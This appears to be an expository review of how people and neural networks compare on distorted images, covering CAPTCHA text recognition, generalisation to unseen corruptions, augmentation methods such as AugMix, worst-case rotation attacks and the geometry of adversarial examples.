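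That gap is much less certain than it looks. The solvers' figures came from earlier papers. The 99.8 per cent is the score of Goodfellow and colleagues' network on reCAPTCHA, and nobody ran that network on the CAPTCHAs the participants saw. The human figures measure accuracy only indirectly. Searles and colleagues showed each text CAPTCHA to three people and counted how often at least two gave the same answer. Two people who both type O for 0 count as a success, while three who read the right letters but differ over capitals count as a failure. When the researchers ignored capitals, agreement rose from 84 to 93 per cent for simple text, from 50 to 73 per cent for masked text and from 62 to 90 per cent for moving text.

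The difference in speed is probably more reliable, since few people can read and type several characters in under a second. But it depends on the kind of solver. Wang and colleagues found that general multimodal models took about as long as people, and cost about as much, on CAPTCHAs that mainly test recognition.

People read distorted text better than Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 in a direct test. Uppur, Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *Improving CAPTCHA Robustness via Controlled Image Corruptions*, applied seven corruptions to text CAPTCHAs, each at five levels of severity, using software from Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark. They asked both models to identify the text, and gave 23 people aged 20 to 25 a random selection of 20 images each. On uncorrupted images, the models scored 90 per cent and the people 100 per cent. Averaged over the seven corruptions, the models' score fell from 85 per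 cent at the mildest level to 34 per cent at the most severe, and the people's score fell from 99 to 81 per cent.

| Most severe level | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic warping | 50% | 91.3% |
| Motion blur | 25% | 87.0% |
| Zoom blur | 25% | 65.2% |
| Impulse noise | 25% | 66.7% |
| Shot noise | 37.5% | 58.3% |
| Snow | 37.5% | 100% |
| Speckle noise | 37.5% | 100% |

The test was small. Nearly all the models' scores are multiples of 12.5, which suggests that each score is based on about eight answers, so one more correct answer would raise a score by 12.5 points. The overall gap is too large and consistent to be due to chance, but the differences between corruptions may be largely chance.

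Elastic warping is much like the warps of 2005, but this time people did far better than the models. One likely reason is that Uppur and colleagues prompted the models without training them on the corruptions. Fine-tuning made even a small model nearly perfect on the distorted words in Wu and colleagues' benchmark, so similar training might well close this gap too. The models also had to read whole strings, whereas the networks of 2005 received one character at a time.

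The amount of training data matters even for solvers built to read CAPTCHAs. Inside Science reported that a system from the company Vicarious needed far fewer training examples than other leading methods of its time. It read 66.6 per cent of reCAPTCHAs, while people read 87.4 per cent.

People also outperform models on some images without text. *GestaltBench* (2026) tests whether models can join local cues into a whole figure. On 16 selection puzzles, seven people found the exact set of targets 66 per cent of the time, while three models averaged 21 per cent. The models solved none of the puzzles in three of the four families but beat people in the fourth, by 83 to 57 per cent.

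### Whether the comparison was fair

Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, warn that many claims of machines outperforming people rest on poorly described human tests. They ask researchers to give both sides matching trials, allow for differences such as memory and fatigue, and report who took part. The 2005 study meets much of this standard. It tested people and the network on characters from the same test conditions, and it described the human readers, although they were employees of a software company and so not typical of the public.

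The readers had no time limit and took 19 seconds for ten characters, or about two seconds each, including typing. Some may have given up early on the hardest ones, since the only reward was entry in a raffle for a games console. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* draws on the psychologist Chaz Firestone's distinction between performance and competence, which recognises that a poor score can result from how a task is set as well as from a lack of ability.

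Both the people and the network were told where each character was. In the companion study, people read strings of eight characters while the network received single ones, and the study acknowledges that this made the comparison invalid under heavy clutter. It also says that boxes would probably not help people much, because people are so good at finding letters. The results for thin arcs suggest that boxes may not have helped at all. People in the companion study identified more than 90 per cent of the characters in strings at every number of thin arcs except the highest, whereas people's accuracy on boxed characters fell quickly above a density of 1.5. However, the two studies varied the arcs differently, and the companion study used only one image at each setting.

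Supplying the locations also removed the part of the task that people then did better than programs. On Microsoft's CAPTCHAs with decoy arcs, 38 people in the companion study still identified about 90 per cent of the characters, and the researchers had no program that could match them. The 2005 result therefore covers only character recognition, which is one part of reading a CAPTCHA. Google's network later read whole reCAPTCHA strings without being given the locations, but Goodfellow and colleagues did not report a human score on those images. Their figure of 98 per cent for human operators refers to house numbers. The Loop's *Why CAPTCHAS have gotten so difficult* (2019) quotes a claim from The Verge that people managed only 33 per cent on the most distorted text, but does not describe how this was measured.

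The networks and the human readers differed most in how much practice they had. If each reader saw one screen for each of the 33 settings, they read 330 characters, ten per setting, and the paper mentions no practice round. Vision researchers often allow much more practice. In *Grouping in object recognition*, a study of letter identification, the experimenters discarded each person's first 2,000 trials with a font, because people learning a new alphabet improve rapidly over that period. Fewer trials can also help. *The time course of stimulus-specific perceptual learning* (Bennett, Hashemi and colleagues, 2024) cites a face identification task in which 105 trials produced a lasting improvement specific to the faces practised. Readers who had practised on rippled letters would probably have scored higher, but none of these studies shows by how much.

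Whether this comparison is fair depends on its purpose. A CAPTCHA designer needs to know how unpractised visitors compare with a trained solver, and the 2005 study measured this for single characters. Testing whether networks are inherently better at recognising letters would require giving people comparable practice or training the network less.

In the study, the same group of people read all seven kinds of distortion, while each network was tested only on the kind it had trained on. For global warp, the researchers trained a new network for each strength. Mixing familiar distortions raised the error only slightly, from 3.5 per cent for the strongest local warp alone to 5.2 per cent with moderate rotation, scaling and global warp added. But the researchers did not test any network on a distortion absent from its training, so the results cannot show that the networks were better than people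 at reading distorted letters in general.

*Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2020) shows how misleading such a test can be. The researchers trained a network to tell whether an image contained a closed outline among other lines. It scored 99.95 per cent on new images of the same kind, while people scored 88.4 per cent. The researchers then varied the drawings without retraining the network. It still did well on many variations, including some curved outlines, but its accuracy fell almost to chance when the lines changed colour or thickness. People scored 90.5 per cent when the lines were white instead of black.

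## What happens when the distortion was not in the training set

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) tested networks on distortions absent from their training, unlike the 2005 study of letters. It used photographs of objects and compared the networks with people.

### Networks trained on some distortions and tested on others

The photographs came from ImageNet, a public collection sorted into 1,000 categories, more than 100 of which are dog breeds. People rarely name objects so precisely, so the researchers grouped some of the categories into 16 everyday classes, such as dog, car, chair and bottle. Random guessing among these classes gives an accuracy of 6.25 per cent.

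People classified images in twelve experiments, each of which changed the images in a different way, such as lowering the contrast, blurring, rotating by quarter turns or adding uniform noise, which changes the brightness of each pixel by a random amount. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern for another 200, and the person then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The researchers kept the viewing time short to limit the effect of signals that the brain sends back to earlier stages, because networks of the type tested pass an image through their layers only once. Three to six people took part in each experiment, after about ten minutes of practice, and they completed 82,880 trials in all.

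Three well-known networks, trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, did about as well as people on greyscale images and on images with reversed colours. People did slightly better at low contrast and much better with uniform noise, blur and rotation. Under strong noise, one network labelled nearly every image a bottle.

The researchers then trained new ResNet-50 networks on distorted images. ResNet-50 is a widely used convolutional design with 50 layers. Each network in the first group was trained on a single distortion, at the strengths used in the test, and beat people on that distortion by a large margin. This agrees with the 2005 results for letters, although people would probably have scored higher if they had seen each image for more than a fifth of a second.

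Compared with training on ordinary colour photographs, training on one distortion sometimes slightly raised accuracy on another and sometimes lowered it. Most strikingly, a network trained on uniform noise scored close to chance on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns randomly chosen pixels black or white, and vice versa. The two kinds of noise look much alike to a person.

A second group of networks trained on uniform noise and one other distortion in equal parts. They did better than the first group, even on a few distortions they had not trained on, but they had also trained for twice as long. A network that trained for that long on uniform noise alone also improved, so the second distortion may have added little.

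The researchers trained two networks on eight distortions each, leaving out uniform noise for one and salt-and-pepper noise for the other. Each network reached high accuracy on its eight distortions, but only 11 to 14 per cent on the noise it had not seen. Networks trained on the missing noise scored above 70 per cent on it, so the noisy images contained enough information for a much better result.

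Geirhos and colleagues had human scores for uniform noise but not for salt-and-pepper noise. Based on informal comparisons, they expected people to do about as well on both.

### Wider spacing in a CAPTCHA

CAPTCHA solvers can fail after an even smaller change. *Common Sense, Cortex, and CAPTCHA* (2017), Vicarious' account of its own solver, reports that convolutional networks trained on CAPTCHAs, such as Google's reCAPTCHA reader, performed poorly when the letters moved slightly further apart. Vicarious' solver, the Recursive Cortical Network (George and colleagues, *Science*, 2017), remained accurate as the letters spread. The company made the test images itself and was promoting a rival method, but the result fits with Le and colleagues' finding that a one-pixel change in spacing lowered their networks' accuracy.

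One possible reason is that the Google network has a separate output layer for each letter, and each layer can learn roughly where its letter usually appears. Suppose the letters stand 20 pixels apart and a designer adds 3 pixels to every gap, a change that a reader would hardly notice. If the first letter stays in place, the second moves by 3 pixels, but the eighth moves by 21, to about where a ninth letter would have been.

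Vicarious' solver learned individual characters separately from their arrangement. It also represented a letter's outline separately from its surface, and objects separately from their background. A single model solved 64.4 per cent of CAPTCHAs from the commercial product BotDetect, 57.4 per cent of Yahoo's and 57.1 per cent of PayPal's. When the company tuned a model to a single style, accuracy rose to as much as 90 per cent.

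George, Lázaro-Gredilla and Guntupalli (2020) similarly reported in *From CAPTCHA to Commonsense* that types of noise absent from training harmed a convolutional network much more than they harmed the company's model. They also note that people can solve a new style of CAPTCHA without any training on it.

### Why the skill does not carry over

Training rewards a network for using any feature that predicts the label in the training images, whether or not a person would use it. George and colleagues note that a convolutional network can learn to classify QR codes and even patterns of noise, a task people find very hard. Such features may disappear or become misleading when the distortion changes.

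The two noises in the 2018 experiment show how this could happen. Before adding either one, the researchers made the image grey and reduced its contrast to 30 per cent. If $x_0$ is a pixel's original brightness, from 0 to 1, its new brightness is

$$x = 0.3\,x_0 + 0.35$$

which always lies between 0.35 and 0.65. Salt-and-pepper noise then sets some pixels to 0 or 1 and leaves the rest alone. Every pure black or white pixel is therefore noise, and every other pixel is intact. A network could do well by learning to ignore the extreme pixels and trust the others. Uniform noise shifts every pixel by a random amount between $-w$ and $w$, so no pixel is reliable and the same rule would be of little use.

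A difference in noise strength does not seem to explain the failure. Uniform noise has a variance of $w^2/3$ before clipping to the range from 0 to 1. Salt-and-pepper noise that replaces a share $p$ of the pixels has a variance of $p/4$ on a mid-grey area. With $w=0.35$ and $p=0.2$, values the researchers used in training, the variances are 0.041 and 0.050. The explanation based on extreme pixels is only plausible, because Geirhos and colleagues did not examine which features their networks had learned.

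Another explanation concerns frequency. A calculation called the Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves make up broad areas of light and dark, while high-frequency waves make up edges and fine detail. In natural photographs, the strength of the waves falls roughly as $a/f$, where $f$ is the frequency and $a$ is a constant. Noise that varies independently from pixel to pixel has about the same strength, $\sigma$, at every frequency. The ratio of image to noise is then

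$$\frac{a/f}{\sigma}=\frac{a}{f\sigma}$$

The noise is stronger than the image at every frequency above $a/\sigma$, and doubling the noise halves the range in which the image is stronger. Training on such noise should therefore push a network to rely on low frequencies. This should help with other distortions that damage fine detail, but may reduce accuracy in fog, which mainly disturbs the low frequencies.

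In 2019, Yin and colleagues found that training with Gaussian noise, whose values follow a bell curve, improved accuracy under high-frequency corruptions but reduced it under fog and low contrast. But frequency cannot fully explain the results, because uniform and salt-and-pepper noise both vary independently from pixel to pixel and so cover the same frequencies.

Some researchers attribute these failures to networks' reliance on texture. A network may recognise an elephant more by the pattern of its skin than by its outline, and noise or snow can destroy the pattern while leaving the outline visible. People rely heavily on shape, and George and colleagues observe that people can recognise a chair made of ice the first time they see one.

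If texture is the problem, training on images with the wrong textures should help. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, tested this by giving training photographs the textures of randomly chosen paintings. A network first converts the photograph and the painting into features, $c$ and $s$. The program then calculates

$$\sigma(s)\,\frac{c-\mu(c)}{\sigma(c)}+\mu(s)$$

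where $\mu$ is the average of a feature over the image and $\sigma$ is now its standard deviation. The result keeps the photograph's layout but takes its averages and spreads from the painting, and a second network turns it back into an image.

The researchers tested texture replacement on CIFAR-100, a set of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in 100 classes. It raised accuracy on corrupted images from 48.8 to 62.3 per cent. TrivialAugment alone, which applies a randomly chosen simple change such as a rotation or a shift in colour, raised it to 65.9 per cent, and the two together raised it to 70.1 per cent. Replacing textures helps, but the benefit may come partly from variety in general. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) also cites a large 2024 evaluation that contradicted several explanations based on biases of this sort.

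Yang and colleagues looked for the problem inside the network. If $z$ is a feature's output for a clean image $x$, and $\hat z$ is its output for the corrupted image $h(x)$, they measured the feature's sensitivity as

$$\frac{\|z-\hat z\|}{\|x-h(x)\|}$$

In ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, the share of features with low sensitivity to Gaussian noise and fog fell from the early layers to the deep ones. The researchers then switched off half the features in the first stage and retrained only a final layer on clean images. The network lost less accuracy under corruption when it kept the less sensitive half. But the researchers ranked the features separately for each corruption, so the experiment does not show that the same features would also be less sensitive to a new one.

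### Training on a broad mix of changes

The 2018 results suggested that adding distortions to the training set would do little to make a network robust to any distortion left out. But Rusak and colleagues found in 2020 that training with Gaussian noise also improved robustness to a range of other corruptions if they tuned the strength of the noise carefully.

Siedel and colleagues also found that noise helped. They added it to patches of the training images, leaving out every type of noise that appeared in their test sets. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small photographs, adding noise to one training method raised accuracy on corrupted images from 72.9 to 85.0 per cent. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the same change raised it only from 26.4 to 27.5 per cent.

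AugMix, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses a mixture of simple changes. The program applies several short chains of random operations, such as rotating or shearing the image, and blends the results with the original:

$$x_{\text{mix}} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{k} v_i\,g_i(x)$$

Here $g_i$ is a chain of operations, the random weights $v_i$ add up to 1, and $m$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Training also penalises the network for predicting different probabilities for the original and two mixed versions of it. The aim is to keep the network's answer stable under many kinds of change, including ones the program never produces.

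Researchers usually test such methods on Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark. Its ImageNet version, ImageNet-C, has three types of noise, four of blur, four weather or lighting effects, and four digital changes such as JPEG compression. A common score is the mean corruption error, which compares a network's errors with those of AlexNet, an influential network from 2012:

$$\text{mCE}=\frac{100}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{c,s}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{c,s}}$$

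where $E_{c,s}$ is the error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. A score of 100 means that a network does as badly as AlexNet, and lower is better.

Yang and colleagues report that ResNet-50 scores 76.7 with ordinary training and 72.8 with AugMix. ConvNeXt-base, a larger and newer network trained with a modern combination of methods, scores 53.6. Yang and colleagues' own method repeatedly selects stable features during training and replaces the others with altered copies of the stable ones. It reduced ResNet-50's score to 72.4 and ConvNeXt-base's to 50.7, but lowered accuracy on clean images by about one percentage point.

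Other tests report the average accuracy over all corruptions and severities, which is random accuracy with $\theta$ specifying the type of corruption and its severity. Siedel and colleagues reached 93.54 per cent on CIFAR-10-C, the corrupted version of CIFAR-10. They trained on a mixture of real photographs and generated images, gave some of them the textures of paintings, and added TrivialAugment, noise and random erasing, which blanks out part of an image. The same network classified 97.01 per cent of clean images correctly, so the corruptions lowered its accuracy by about 3.5 points. The best networks in the study scored lower on harder datasets, with 74.9 per cent on the corrupted version of CIFAR-100 and about 50 per cent on that of TinyImageNet.

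### Whether the test corruptions were really unseen

A high score on CIFAR-10-C does not show that training carries over to new distortions if the test corruptions are similar to the changes used in training. TrivialAugment, for example, can change an image's brightness and contrast, which are two of the benchmark's 15 corruptions. AugMix leaves out operations that duplicate the benchmark's corruptions, but a training operation can still resemble a test corruption without being identical to it.

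Mintun and colleagues argued in 2021 that changes to training images help mainly with corruptions that look similar to those changes. They assembled a second set of corruptions, called C-bar, chosen to be unlike those in the original benchmark. Siedel and colleagues tested their own networks on both sets.

| Accuracy on corrupted images | CIFAR-10, original set | CIFAR-10, C-bar | TinyImageNet, original set | TinyImageNet, C-bar |
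|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops and flips only | 71.6% | 70.5% | 24.7% | 31.0% |
| Random erasing | 72.9% | 78.4% | 26.4% | 32.1% |
| AugMix | 86.6% | 82.5% | 36.1% | 34.0% |
| TrivialAugment | 87.1% | 84.3% | 39.6% | 37.4% |
| Synthetic images, painting textures and TrivialAugment | 91.4% | 86.1% | 49.3% | 44.7% |

On CIFAR-10, the network without special training (first row) performed about equally well on the two sets. AugMix gained 15 points on the original set and 12 on C-bar, so most of its benefit carried over. On TinyImageNet, it gained more than 11 points on the original set but only 3 on C-bar. Random erasing gained only 1 point on CIFAR-10's original set but 8 on C-bar, presumably because some C-bar corruptions also hide parts of the image.

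The network that reached 93.54 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10-C scored 88.4 per cent on C-bar, which means its error rate rose from 6.5 to 11.6 per cent. That is still far below the 29.5 per cent error of the network without special training. These results partly support Mintun and colleagues' argument. Similarity between training and test changes accounts for some of the improvement on the original benchmark, but training on varied images also helps with corruptions chosen to be different.

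The results on ImageNet are more favourable to AugMix. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, it reduced the mean corruption error relative to ordinary ResNet-50 training by 3.9 points on ImageNet-C and 4.6 points on C-bar. The share of a method's benefit that carries over seems to depend on the images as well as the corruptions.

Researchers have also had the original benchmark since 2019, and they keep methods that do well on it. Even if no training image contains fog, years of choosing methods by their scores on foggy images can favour those that happen to suit fog. C-bar, introduced in 2021, is now open to the same problem.

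### Snow and rain on traffic signs

Broad training can also lower accuracy on unseen distortions. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *From Snow to Rain*, trained small networks to recognise 14 types of traffic sign and tested them in snow and rain at five levels of severity. In the heaviest rain, a network trained only on clear images was right 57.9 per cent of the time, compared with 29.7 per cent for one trained with AugMix. In the heaviest snow, the AugMix network was right about 55 per cent of the time, which was also worse than the network trained only on clear images.

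The network trained with AugMix was also overconfident. In the heaviest rain, its confidence scores differed from its accuracy by an average of 54.6 percentage points. A driver or control program that relied on those scores would have had little warning of the errors.

The test may have been unfavourable to AugMix. The networks had only two convolutional layers, the images were 32 by 32 pixels, and the researchers replaced AugMix's usual penalty for inconsistent predictions with an ordinary loss. The result is still a counterexample to the idea that more variety in training always helps.

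A generator that had learned what snow or rain does to an image gave better results. Training on its random variations at the highest severity gave 76.1 per cent accuracy in the heaviest snow, but only 59.2 per cent in the heaviest rain, barely more than training on clear images. Training on milder rain raised the accuracy in the heaviest rain to 66.1 per cent, so matching the test's severity was not the best choice for rain. But snow and rain were no longer unseen distortions for these networks, and the method requires someone to know in advance what weather to expect.

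### Large models and people

Many image models are pretrained on a very large general dataset and then fine-tuned for a particular task. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (Alexis, Giannopoulos and Gunopulos, 2026) cites evidence that this pretraining makes models more robust when conditions change, but says that fine-tuning on corrupted images is still not enough when the damage is severe. The paper's method trains a network to give a distorted image the same internal features that a pretrained network gives the clean one. It trains a separate network for each known distortion, such as the loss of 90 per cent of the pixels, so it does not address distortions that nobody anticipated.

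In Siedel and colleagues' experiments, a network pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on TinyImageNet classified 54.6 per cent of corrupted images correctly without any of their special training. Their usual network, trained on TinyImageNet alone, classified 24.6 per cent correctly. However, the pretrained network was also much better on clean images, at 87.9 per cent compared with 62.0. Corruption therefore lowered accuracy by 33 points for the pretrained network and 37 for the other. The comparison probably overstates what pretraining would do for unfamiliar objects, because the two networks also differed in design and TinyImageNet's pictures come from ImageNet.

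By 2021, the largest models had mostly caught up with people at recognising distorted photographs shown only briefly. In a follow-up study that year, Geirhos and several of his colleagues tested models trained on much larger collections, some with hundreds of millions of images. The best models were more accurate than people on most of the distorted image sets, although they still made different mistakes. People again saw each image for only a fifth of a second, so the study did not compare the models with people who had longer to look.

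On distorted text, however, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 fell far behind people under severe corruption in a small CAPTCHA test by Uppur and colleagues. Newer models have since replaced both. The two tests differ in the task, the viewing time and the models, so they do not settle whether the latest models match people on unfamiliar distortions.

This comparison is also becoming harder to make. Geirhos and colleagues created every distorted image themselves, so the noise they left out of training was certainly new to their 2018 networks. Training data drawn from much of the web probably includes foggy, blurred and heavily compressed images, and perhaps examples from the benchmarks. Unless a model's developer publishes that data, an outside tester cannot establish that a distortion was absent from it.

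## Average and worst-case accuracy within one family of transformations

Even when the test distortions come from the same family as the training distortions, a network can fail if someone looks for the setting that defeats it. Suppose a network misreads an image under 2 per cent of the rotations and shifts it trained on. A tester who draws one setting at random will see a correct answer 98 per cent of the time. The chance that the network passes $k$ independent random tests is

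$$(1-0.02)^k$$

which is about 82 per cent for ten tests and 13 per cent for a hundred. A tester who tries every setting always finds a failure.

### A search over 775 rotations and shifts

Engstrom and colleagues measured this gap in real networks. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of about 10 per cent of the image's size in each direction, which is 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 pixels for ImageNet. Any such change is described by just an angle, a horizontal shift and a vertical shift, so they could cover the range with a grid of 31 angles, 5 horizontal shifts and 5 vertical shifts, or 775 settings for each image. Grid accuracy is the share of images that a network classifies correctly at all 775 settings. True worst-case accuracy may be lower, because the grid skips the settings between its points.

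The table gives results from the 2019 version of the study. Random augmentation drew a new setting from the allowed range each time an image appeared in training. Worst-of-10 training drew ten random settings and used the most damaging one.

| Network | Unchanged images | One random setting | All 775 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, random augmentation | 99.5% | 99.4% | 95.8% |
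| MNIST, worst-of-10 | 99.5% | 99.4% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, random augmentation | 90.0% | 90.9% | 58.9% |
| CIFAR-10, worst-of-10 | 91.3% | 92.4% | 69.2% |
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
| ImageNet, random augmentation | 66.0% | 68.6% | 32.9% |
| ImageNet, worst-of-10 | 76.1% | 73.2% | 52.8% |

On CIFAR-10, the network trained with augmentation was as accurate on randomly rotated and shifted images as on unchanged ones. However, it misclassified 41 per cent of the images at one or more settings in the grid. Since only about 9 per cent of random tests failed, the network must have misclassified those vulnerable images at roughly 22 per cent of settings on average (9.1 divided by 41.1), so an attacker would not have to search for long.

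Random augmentation leaves such failures in place because it lowers the average loss. If an image is misclassified at 2 per cent of settings, random sampling picks one of those settings only about once in 50 passes through the data, and in the other 49 the network already classifies the image correctly. Combining transformations also makes failures more common. The augmented CIFAR-10 network classified 76.3 per cent of images correctly at every rotation in the grid and 79.0 per cent at every shift, but only 58.9 per cent at every combination. Training on a wider range, with rotations of up to 40 degrees, raised the last figure only to 61.7 per cent.

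On ImageNet, augmentation hardly changed grid accuracy and lowered accuracy on unchanged images by ten points. One likely reason for the small change is that ordinary ImageNet training already includes random cropping, which shifts the picture. Without cropping in training, grid accuracy was 16.5 per cent. The result also depends on whether the transformation cuts off the picture's edges. When Engstrom and colleagues first added a black border to prevent this, augmentation raised grid accuracy from 15.4 to 28.5 per cent, still far below the random accuracy of 67.8 per cent in that test.

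Accuracy also depends on how a program fills the empty corners. A CIFAR-10 network trained on augmented images with black corners scored 59.9 per cent on the grid when the corners were black, but 40.6 per cent when the researchers filled them with a mirror image of the picture.

### Why ten guesses beat a gradient attack

An attacker with white-box access might try to save time by following the gradient. The attack starts from a random angle and random shifts, calculates how the loss changes with each, and adjusts them in the direction that raises the loss. Engstrom and colleagues ran this attack for 200 steps on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, which left accuracy at 62.7 per cent, no lower than a single random draw. Choosing the worst of ten random settings reduced accuracy to 20.1 per cent, using only the network's outputs.

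To find out why, the researchers plotted the loss against the angle and the shift. The plots had many separate peaks, most of them low, and the MNIST plots also had large flat areas. A gradient attack stops at the nearest peak, or finds no slope to follow. The angles that fool a network also tend to lie in separate patches, so a network may be wrong at one angle and right at angles on either side of it. Random guesses can land in any of these patches.

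When gradient attacks change individual pixels, by contrast, the local maxima of the loss that they reach usually have similar values, so it matters little which one an attack finds. Grid search is impossible for these attacks because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and trying just two options for each would take $2^{3072}$ tests.

Ten guesses lowered the accuracy of the augmented CIFAR-10 network much less, to 79.9 per cent. If every image had the same 9 per cent chance of failing at a random setting, only about 39 per cent would have survived ten guesses, so the failures were concentrated in a minority of the images. For the same reason, surviving ten guesses is weak evidence that an image has no bad setting, and accuracy on the grid was only 58.9 per cent.

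### Training on the worst of ten, and voting

A grid search at every step of adversarial training would make it hundreds of times slower, and gradients are unreliable for rotations, so Engstrom and colleagues calculated the loss on ten random transformations of each image and updated the weights using only the highest. This takes about six times as long as ordinary training. Compared with random augmentation, it raised grid accuracy by 10 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 20 on ImageNet, and it avoided the loss of accuracy on unchanged ImageNet pictures.

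The researchers also tried voting, which needs no new training. The program makes several copies of the image, randomly rotates each by up to 15 degrees and shifts it by up to 5 per cent, and returns the label the network gives most often. If an attacker has chosen a rotation and shift from a small range that the network misclassifies, many of the copies will fall outside that range. Voting raised the augmented networks' grid accuracy from 58.9 to 69.7 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 32.9 to 44.5 per cent on ImageNet. The best combinations of voting and worst-of-10 training reached 81.5 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 56.5 per cent on ImageNet.

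Voting works only if the network can classify the transformed copies correctly. It lowered the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on unchanged images from 92.6 to 80.4 per cent, because that network had not been trained on rotations.

### Penalising changes in the answer

Worst-of-10 training rewards a network for giving the right label to a transformed image. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, added a penalty for answering differently when the image moves. If $x'$ is the transformed copy of $x$, the network minimises

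$$L(f(x'),y)+\lambda\,D\big(f(x'),f(x)\big)$$

where $D$ measures the difference between the network's outputs for the two images, for example with the KL divergence, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

On CIFAR-10, the penalty raised the grid accuracy of worst-of-10 training from 71.2 to 77.5 per cent. When training used only one random copy of each image, the penalty raised grid accuracy from 58.3 to 73.5 per cent. This was slightly better than worst-of-10 training without the penalty and took much less computation. These figures may slightly overstate the benefit, because Yang and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by its results on the test images, but they found that a wide range of values beat training without the penalty.

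The best CIFAR-10 result in the paper, 78.9 per cent, came from using gradients to find the transformed copies during training. The same kind of search was a poor attack. Against one network trained this way, it left accuracy at 88.2 per cent, while grid search lowered it to 77.7 per cent. This may be because training needs a supply of difficult examples, whereas a test has to find a failure wherever one exists.

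Yang and colleagues also checked whether 775 settings are enough. A grid of 7,500 lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 2.5 percentage points in the networks they tested, so the smaller grid slightly overstates worst-case accuracy.

With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, robustness to rotations provably need not reduce ordinary accuracy, provided that rotating an image within the allowed range never changes its label. In practice, adding the penalty to worst-of-10 training lowered accuracy on unchanged CIFAR-10 images from 91.8 to 90.4 per cent. On photographs of house numbers, which naturally vary in tilt, the penalty had almost no effect on ordinary accuracy and raised grid accuracy from 90.4 to 92.7 per cent.

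### Why random noise must be much larger than a chosen change

With rotations, failures are common enough to find by guessing. With small changes to individual pixels, failures can be very close to an image and yet almost impossible to hit by chance. The reason is geometric, and a linear classifier shows it most simply. Such a classifier chooses between two labels according to whether $w\cdot x+b$ is positive or negative, where $w\cdot x$ multiplies each input value by its weight and adds up the results. The boundary between the labels is flat, and its distance from an image $x_0$ is

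$$r=\frac{|w\cdot x_0+b|}{\|w\|_2}$$

An attacker who knows $w$ moves the image straight towards the boundary and reaches it with a change of length $r$.

Now suppose that chance picks the direction. Let $u$ be the direction straight towards the boundary and $v$ a random direction, both of length 1. A change of length $t$ along $v$ moves the image only $t\,|v\cdot u|$ towards the boundary, or away from it, in which case the opposite change moves it closer. In $d$ dimensions, the squares of the $d$ components of $v$ add up to 1. No direction is favoured, so each square averages $1/d$, and so does $(v\cdot u)^2$. The typical size of $|v\cdot u|$ is therefore $1/\sqrt d$, and the random change reaches the boundary when

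$$t\approx\sqrt d\;r$$

A CIFAR-10 image has $d=32\times32\times3=3{,}072$ colour values, so $\sqrt d$ is about 55. If the values run from 0 to 1 and the boundary is 0.1 away, the attacker can cross it by changing a typical value by 0.0018, about half a step on the usual 255-step scale. Random noise would have to change a typical value by 0.1, or about 25 steps. Noise only twice as long as the attacker's change would have less than one chance in $10^{100}$ of crossing the boundary.

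*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proved that the required length is of order $\sqrt d\,r$ with high probability. It extended the result to networks with curved boundaries, as long as the curvature near the image is small enough. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) derived the same scaling for both kinds of noise, assuming a linear classifier with random weights, and found that the predictions also worked well for deep networks.

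Fawzi and colleagues also considered an attacker with limited freedom, who receives $m$ random directions and may combine them in any way. The shortest successful change then has a length of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\;r$$

If $m$ is 1 per cent of $d$, the attacker needs a change only ten times as long as the shortest possible one, and it may still be too faint to notice. On four combinations of network and dataset, with $m$ between a quarter and a hundredth of $d$, the measured lengths were on average within 10 per cent of those this formula predicts. Fawzi and colleagues also changed a network's answer by adding faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" to a picture. Mostly random noise can therefore still be dangerous if someone controls a small part of it.

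### What errors in noise imply about nearby errors

The same geometry links a network's error rate in noise to the distance of its nearest adversarial example. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, added Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every value of an image. The part of this noise that points towards a flat boundary also has standard deviation $\sigma$, whatever the number of dimensions. A linear classifier makes an error when that part exceeds $r$. If $\mu$ is the error rate and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$, then

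$$\mu=\Phi(-r/\sigma)\qquad\text{and so}\qquad r=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

With $\sigma=0.1$ and an error rate of 1 per cent, the nearest error is 0.23 away. The noise has a typical length of $\sigma\sqrt d$, which for a CIFAR-10 image is 5.54, or 24 times that distance. Lowering the error rate to one noisy copy in a million would increase the distance to the nearest error to only 0.48.

Ford and colleagues tested this formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each image, they found the noise level that gave a 1 per cent error rate, then used a gradient attack to look for the nearest error. Most images lay close to the linear prediction. A boundary that is roughly flat near the image and causes occasional errors in noise will also have errors very close to the image, so they concluded that adversarial examples do not require strangely shaped boundaries.
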